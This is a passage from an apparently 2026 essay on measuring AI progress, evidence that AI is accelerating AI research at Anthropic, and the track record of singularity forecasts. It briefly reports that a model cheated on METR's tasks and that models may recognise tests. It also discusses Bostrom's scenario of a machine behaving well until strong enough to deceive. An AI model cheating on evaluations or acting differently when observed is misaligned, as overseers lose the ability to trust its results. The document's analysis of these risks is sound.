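The same arithmetic suggests why time horizons double. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of finishing a task of

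ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps. That is 13.5 steps at 95 per cent and 69 at 99 per cent. Roughly speaking, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage. Real models can notice a mistake and go back, so their steps are not independent, but a steady fall in errors would still lengthen the horizon faster and faster.

Epoch builds a similar threshold into its index. It assumes that a model with ability C gets a score of

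1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how steeply scores rise. The score stays near zero while C is well below D and approaches 100 per cent once C is well above it. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds went from 1 in favour and 19 against to about 41 to 1 in favour, a factor of nearly 800. They would have had to double about every six weeks. That is fast, but it needs no sudden change in ability at any point in those 14 months.

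The scoring method of ARC-AGI-3 makes low scores even lower. ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model needs, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level therefore gets 25 per cent for it, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Some of the models that scored almost nothing in March may have been able to finish levels, but with many more actions than a person needs.

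Thresholds don't explain every jump in scores. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, the score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. On RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, it rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent. Neither score began near zero, where a threshold could have hidden earlier progress. The odds of success nearly doubled in programming and grew almost fivefold with the robot. Unless scores on the robot test rise unusually steeply with ability, the model's skill with robots grew faster than its skill at programming, and an average over many benchmarks would not show the difference.

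An ability that improves smoothly also gives little warning if nobody can measure it before it crosses the threshold. If a model fails all 43 problems on a test, its true success rate could be anything from zero to about 7 per cent. Models at the two ends of that range may be years apart. To detect the improvement earlier, somebody has to score the individual steps or set easier problems of the same kind.

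### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this for several years before the jumps of 2026. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By their definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings) could hardly do arithmetic with small numbers, but performance improved abruptly at that size.

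Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of scoring. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when they scored it by how much of the answer was wrong. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

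Their paper showed that many jumps come from the scoring, but it did not make jumps easy to predict. In 2024 Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, even with smoother scores, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain point. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in the same year that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model assigns to each wrong option as well as the right one. The jump is also real for a user who needs a whole answer, because a half-right one doesn't help her.

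Developers have had some success at predicting jumps in their own models' abilities. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used much smaller models to predict how accurately GPT-4 would predict text and how often it would solve a set of programming problems. Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models specially on a task, which made the jump appear at a smaller size. This sometimes let them predict when the jump would come for an ordinary model trained with up to four times as much computing power. At the growth rates of recent years, a factor of four gives about a year's notice or less, and whoever owns the small models gets that notice first.

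### Instruments that stopped working

METR's measurements could not show by November 2026 which of its doubling times had given the better forecast, because both forecasts were above 16 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length because it has too few tasks that long. In May, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

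A different problem arose in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some of the tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

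The ECI can continue for longer because Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but nearly perfect scores are a problem for it too. In the formula above, no finite ability gives a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. How much lower matters, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes as large a gain in ability as going from 50 to 91 per cent. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a method that gives better-justified ranges for each score. Two weeks later, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argued that the new method still depends on the value used in place of a perfect score.

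Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its results could misrepresent how it will behave elsewhere. This is a bigger worry for tests of dangerous behaviour than for mathematics scores.

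Models with high scores are not yet good employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, including the two that lead Epoch's index. From the index alone, one would expect working life to have changed already. The change may come late and then quickly, because a job, like the ten-step task, requires many things to go right in a row.

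### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of improving AI, as the equation for self-improvement requires, progress should speed up. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the technologist Ramez Naam drew the opposite conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, pointing out that results on real research tasks at OpenAI were flat. The ECI supported Naam at the time, because Astra's score of 166 was on the line through o1-mini and GPT-5 when it appeared.

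Amodei could see data that Naam could not. METR saw some of it between 12 August and 29 October, when its staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed researchers and examined results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that a feedback loop has begun. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

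The central estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives it as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

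Epoch's public scores now give much the same result. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Fable 5.2 they gained about 24 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. But in August 2025 Anthropic's best model was more than five points behind GPT-5, and Fable 5.2 came out five points ahead of Astra, so part of the acceleration is Anthropic overtaking another company. The best score from any company rose only about 1.3 times as fast after GPT-5 as in the year before it. This is a rough calculation from a few models, but it suggests the field has sped up less than Anthropic has.

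METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it, but was very unsure. If we take these figures at face value, Anthropic was going 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have been going about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons for doubt. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

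In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and individual productivity is different from the company's. A large speedup on some tasks can also mean a much smaller one overall. If AI makes half of the work twelve times faster and doesn't change the other half, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast.

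In a runaway, the pace of progress would keep rising. If AI tools made research twice as fast and then stopped getting more useful, the line on Epoch's chart would be steeper but still straight. METR thought AI's contribution was growing, as one would expect at the start of a runaway, but a rate averaged over a year can't show whether the pace is still rising. METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that might stop progress in the next twelve months. It found no evidence of a serious shortage, but its researchers changed their minds several times while investigating and had little confidence in the conclusion.

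Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. He says, plausibly, that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also agrees that AI is speeding up the research, though he thinks it's hard to say by how much.

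AI companies have set thresholds meant to serve as warnings, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has passed its own. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and did not declare the threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that nobody who had read METR's report could confidently say the threshold had not been crossed. OpenAI, by contrast, has declared that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released that does.

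An alarm is weak when the company itself can interpret it, especially if the evidence is secret. METR's visit worked better because it gave outsiders a brief look at the evidence. Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, and it had finished training the newest of them in September or October. Until Fable 5.2 came out, someone who followed only public models could reasonably have believed that the pace had not changed.

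### What forecasters expected

Good forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, for example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and in 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

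The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, AI systems would outdo the best human programmers about a year later than the scenario's date of March 2027.

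In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that a twofold acceleration in October 2026 puts reality several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The comparison is loose, because *AI 2027* estimates how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, while METR measured how fast benchmark scores were rising, which also depends on computing power. But if he is right, the scenario overestimated what AI could do in 2025 and underestimated how much it would help researchers in 2026.

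People close to the subject were surprised as well. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In late September, 22 researchers published a paper with a new forecast. Some of its extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take people months.

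## Whether belief in the singularity responds to evidence

If belief in the singularity is a religion in the sense its harshest critics mean, we would expect believers to keep their predictions when events go against them. Sceptics could make the same mistake with their own predictions. Both groups have made predictions with specific dates since the 1950s, and some people on each side have publicly changed their minds, so we can check at least roughly whether each group responds to evidence.

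### What the origin of a belief can show

Believers often reply that calling their belief a religion commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Lemaître's theory of the expanding universe resembled a religious story but turned out to be right.

Some believers joke that if the singularity is a religion, it is the only one with a plausible mechanism. They have a point, but a plausible mechanism can still fail, and Good's mechanism depends on returns to research that are still in doubt.

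Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose an unbiased expert has an 80 per cent chance of predicting a singularity if one is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. Her prediction then multiplies the odds of a singularity by four. Now suppose half of all experts want a singularity so badly that they would predict one whatever the evidence. An expert picked at random then has a 90 per cent chance of predicting a singularity if one is coming and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't, so the prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If every expert were biased in this way, their predictions would be worthless as evidence, but they still wouldn't be evidence against a singularity. A known motive is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully instead of trusting their judgement.

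Vinge admitted to such a motive in his 1998 replies. He suspected he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought any researcher who denied having a bias was at least deceiving himself. Yudkowsky's claim that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable moved him so much that he became wary of his own judgement. He noticed that many successful ideologies had made the same two promises, though he added that the promises are sometimes true.

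He also tried to imagine being wrong. He supposed that by 2050 no singularity had happened and somebody had to explain why it had obviously been impossible. His best explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule he had made up, under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, and progress would be disappointing.

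Vinge said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if people kept building large systems by deterministic engineering, but would expect a singularity if they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology. He thought the most powerful systems might be describable in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, came to dominate image recognition after a breakthrough in 2012, and later most of AI. The prediction could have failed but held, although it was vague and other outcomes might also have fitted it.

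### Whether prophets expect to be there

One suspicion about motives is easier to test because it concerns dates. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American (*In the Year 9595*, 2012) that he distrusts anyone who expects the biggest event in human history to happen in their own lifetime. He thinks people should start by assuming they are not special, and he would like for once to hear a prophet predict such an event for 2525 or 7510.

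It is reasonable to be suspicious when people predict that a large change will come in their own lifetimes, but every large change happens in someone's lifetime. People who said in 1939 that physicists might soon release nuclear energy were making this kind of prediction, and they were right.

This suspicion is called the Maes–Garreau law, a name the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had looked for people who publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she reported that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy. She did not write up the talk or keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

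Kelly's law is that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly collected all the predictions of the singularity he could find and assumed that every predictor would live to be 100, which makes the law much easier to satisfy. Even so, only about half of the predictions put the singularity before the predictor's death, which is short of the majority the law requires.

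*How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provided a better test. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers had compiled for the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Ninety-five of these gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, or the year by which the predictor thought the chance was 50%, if there was one. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die.

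Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range. The data also gave little support to the weaker claim that people predict dates within their own lifetimes. In a separate count from the same database, based on a lifespan of 80 years, 31 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 fell after it. For each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27.

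The Maes-Garreau law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive in the year they expected to die, a thirty-year-old would expect it in about fifty years and a sixty-year-old in about twenty. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, which is practically zero.

But these tests are about human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts, a research project, points out that the law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, where a wish to escape death would matter most. Maes's lost data were about uploading, and nobody seems to have repeated her test on a large sample.

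Armstrong and Sotala did find that people favored certain dates, with about a third of the predictions putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That distance is convenient for predictors because it makes their work seem important but leaves little chance that they will be proved wrong during their careers. Fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly close dates could have failed by then.

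Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or some other kind of argument, not whether the predictor was an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not for others.

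Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. AI Impacts (2015) had published an edited version of the database, and Grace thought the groups looked fairly different there too.

| Predictor | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
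| Other people | 13% | 50% |

Each group is very small. It is also unclear how much of the first group's optimism comes from knowledge, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away will probably choose another field.

### Dates that have passed

Early forecasters of AI expected too much too soon. The first entry in the wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* is Turing's 1950 prediction that by 2000 people would often fail to tell a computer's answers from a person's. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In the same year I. J. Good published his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the century.

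Vinge made two claims that people often treat as one. He wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". The thirty years ended in 2023 without any such intelligence. A defender could say that the means existed by then if the methods of 2023 eventually produce one, but nobody could have checked that at the time. His other claim, that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, is clearer. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and that period has not ended.

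Yudkowsky used the slogan "Singularity 2005" when he was young, but he called the year a target, not a prediction. Missing it therefore did not refute a forecast, though it suggests that he badly misjudged the work involved, since people who aim for a date normally think they can meet it.

A forecaster can keep postponing her predicted date in good faith. Suppose she thinks AI depends on a lucky discovery that has a 3.4 per cent chance of happening each year, which gives it an even chance of arriving within twenty years. If ten years pass without it, the same reasoning still gives an even chance within the next twenty. But if her yearly figure is right, the probability of waiting sixty years without the discovery is only one in eight. Long before then, she ought to suspect that 3.4 per cent was too high, at least for the early decades.

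### How people change their minds

The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's midpoint estimate for AI that matches people at practically everything was 2028. By November he had moved it to about 2030 because progress was slower than he had expected. In the spring of 2026, he and his colleagues moved their dates earlier after the length of tasks that AI could complete grew faster than they had assumed.

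The Metaculus community's median date for general AI moved from several decades away in 2020 to about 2031 at the end of 2024, then later again to about 2033 during 2025. Critics complain that the date recedes faster than time passes, and it did in 2025, but the earlier shift toward the present was much larger.

These changes in predicted dates look like responses to news. A forecaster who already knows that next year's news will persuade her to choose a later date should choose it now. Her revisions therefore shouldn't keep going in the same direction, except that her date may move later as time passes without a singularity. But frequent revision isn't enough to make a forecast good, because someone who moves her date after every product launch may be overreacting to the evidence.

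Specialists can be very unsure of their own views. Grace and colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at AI conferences, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers put the chance at 50% by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But when the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and the 69-year gap between their answers makes the thirteen-year change from 2022 to 2023 hard to interpret.

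Several sceptics have also revised their views. In a 2008 blog post, "The Singularity Is Far", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but he thought this less likely than his peers did, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He has since said he was wrong to think people like Kurzweil naive for expecting more computing power to bring such large gains in intelligence.

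Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long mocked predictions like Kurzweil's. In 2023 he said he no longer believed that machines as intelligent as people were hundreds of years away. He said this upset him deeply, so wishful thinking clearly wasn't what changed his mind.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a more careful record than most believers. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. His *predictions scorecard* lists some events as happening "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and others not in his lifetime. He took his lifetime to end on 31 December 2049, so even the predictions in that last group can be checked. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has one section on what he nearly got wrong and another on surprises he had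 not foreseen in 2018.

Later in 2026 he retired the long tables. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few of the dates were coming up and that much had developed in ways nobody expected. He will still report each year on three sets of technologies. His decision is understandable, but it leaves others to track his prediction that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

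### When prophecy fails

The standard account of what believers do after a failed prediction comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the faithful. When no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and possessions could reduce it by persuading others that they had been right.

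In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account after reading Festinger's archived papers. He argues that the group had tried to win converts before the predicted date, and that its members mostly gave up the belief soon afterwards. He also found that the researchers had interfered, and that one had acted as a spiritual authority within the group. If he is right, the most famous case of belief supposedly growing stronger after a failed prophecy is closer to a case of belief weakening.

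Some groups survive a failed prediction. Tens of thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Most gave up the belief when the day passed. A minority concluded that the date had been correct but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew from this minority.

Believers in the singularity could explain away a failed date in the same way, by deciding that the singularity has already happened and is less noticeable than people expected. Altman's statement that we are now in the singularity comes close to this, though he was not defending a date. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 for two decades and described fairly clearly what should happen by each, so events could still clearly prove him wrong.

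Martin's followers could have learned little before 21 December about whether the flood would come. But people who expect a singularity can watch AI improve or fail to improve for years beforehand, and Kokotajlo and Aaronson revised their views after such observations.

### Whether the belief is faith

The logician Bringsjord (2011) made the charge of religion more exact. In an abstract, and in a chapter the next year with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, he argued that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", resting on faith without adequate reasons. The chapter compares the singularity with miracles, since both are weighty, unobserved and distant in time. A sound argument from acceptable premises, or evidence from observation, might justify belief in such an event. Bringsjord and his coauthors find neither in the case for the singularity, so they call its believers fideists. They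 do not claim that the singularity will never happen.

This is a stronger argument than pointing to similarities with the Book of Revelation, because it addresses the reasons for the belief. But it sets too high a standard if it requires either a proof or something close to an observation. Geologists expect another large earthquake on the San Andreas Fault, though it would be weighty, nobody has seen it, and it may be decades away. They estimate its probability from the measured strain in the rock and a theory of how that strain is released, but they cannot prove it will happen. Someone who gives a singularity a 20 per cent chance based on measured trends and an uncertain mechanism reasons in the same way, though from much poorer data.

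Thorstad is about as sceptical as Bringsjord, but his criticism is more useful to a believer who wants to know what to fix, because better evidence about growth could change Thorstad's conclusion.

Bringsjord named one piece of evidence against the singularity in 2011, writing that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to communicate in ordinary language. That was true at the time, but chatbots can now discuss contract law in dozens of languages. If machines' failure at conversation made the singularity less likely, their success must make it more likely, perhaps only slightly. A sceptic could answer that a toddler learns to talk from millions of words and a chatbot from trillions. That difference is real, but Bringsjord's test was how well machines communicate, not how much language they need to learn from.

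In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares some people who fear superintelligence to sceptical theists. He says he does not mean this as an insult and is more sympathetic to fears of superintelligence than most critics are. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding for allowing suffering, so no amount of apparently pointless suffering is evidence against God.

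Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, so that people trust it, and turn on them once it is strong. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that a machine is safe. Danaher worries that anyone who accepts this can no longer learn much from testing, just as a sceptical theist can no longer learn much about God from the state of the world.

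He has identified a real weakness in the argument, but the comparison with God is inexact. Nobody can inspect God's reasons, whereas researchers can look for evidence that is harder for a machine to fake than good behaviour, for example by examining its internal calculations or checking whether weaker systems have started to deceive people. The argument becomes a matter of faith only if its supporter would reject those results too.

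### Tests for both sides

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies the same questions to predictions by optimists and sceptics. One case is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The best experts of the day wrote it, and they were far too hopeful in expecting significant progress from one summer's work. Another is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom many AI researchers ridiculed in the 1960s. He turned out to be right about many of the weaknesses of the programs he criticised.

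Volunteers also marked the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had published ten years earlier, and judged a little over 40 per cent of them true or mostly true. Kurzweil had marked the same year's predictions himself and found 86 per cent correct or essentially correct. Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which lets a sympathetic judge count a prediction as correct when others would not. Brooks also marks his own predictions, and a believer in the singularity might mark them less generously.

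Anyone who believes or doubts that the singularity will happen should give a date or a probability, and describe the event clearly enough that an opponent could judge whether it had happened. They should also say what result would change their mind before the date arrives, and count the opposite result as support for their view. To check for wishful thinking, AI Impacts suggests testing whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. A similar comparison could test whether fear affects people's forecasts.

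By these standards, Kurzweil does well at dating his predictions but badly at grading them. Shermer complained that prophets always expect to see the great event themselves, and in the same column he wrote that machines as intelligent as people were centuries away. An early arrival would prove him wrong, but nobody now alive could confirm that he was right. He ended by joking that the singularity is ten years away and always will be. Taken as a forecast, the joke is worse than Vinge's forecast because it gives no year in which anyone could check it.
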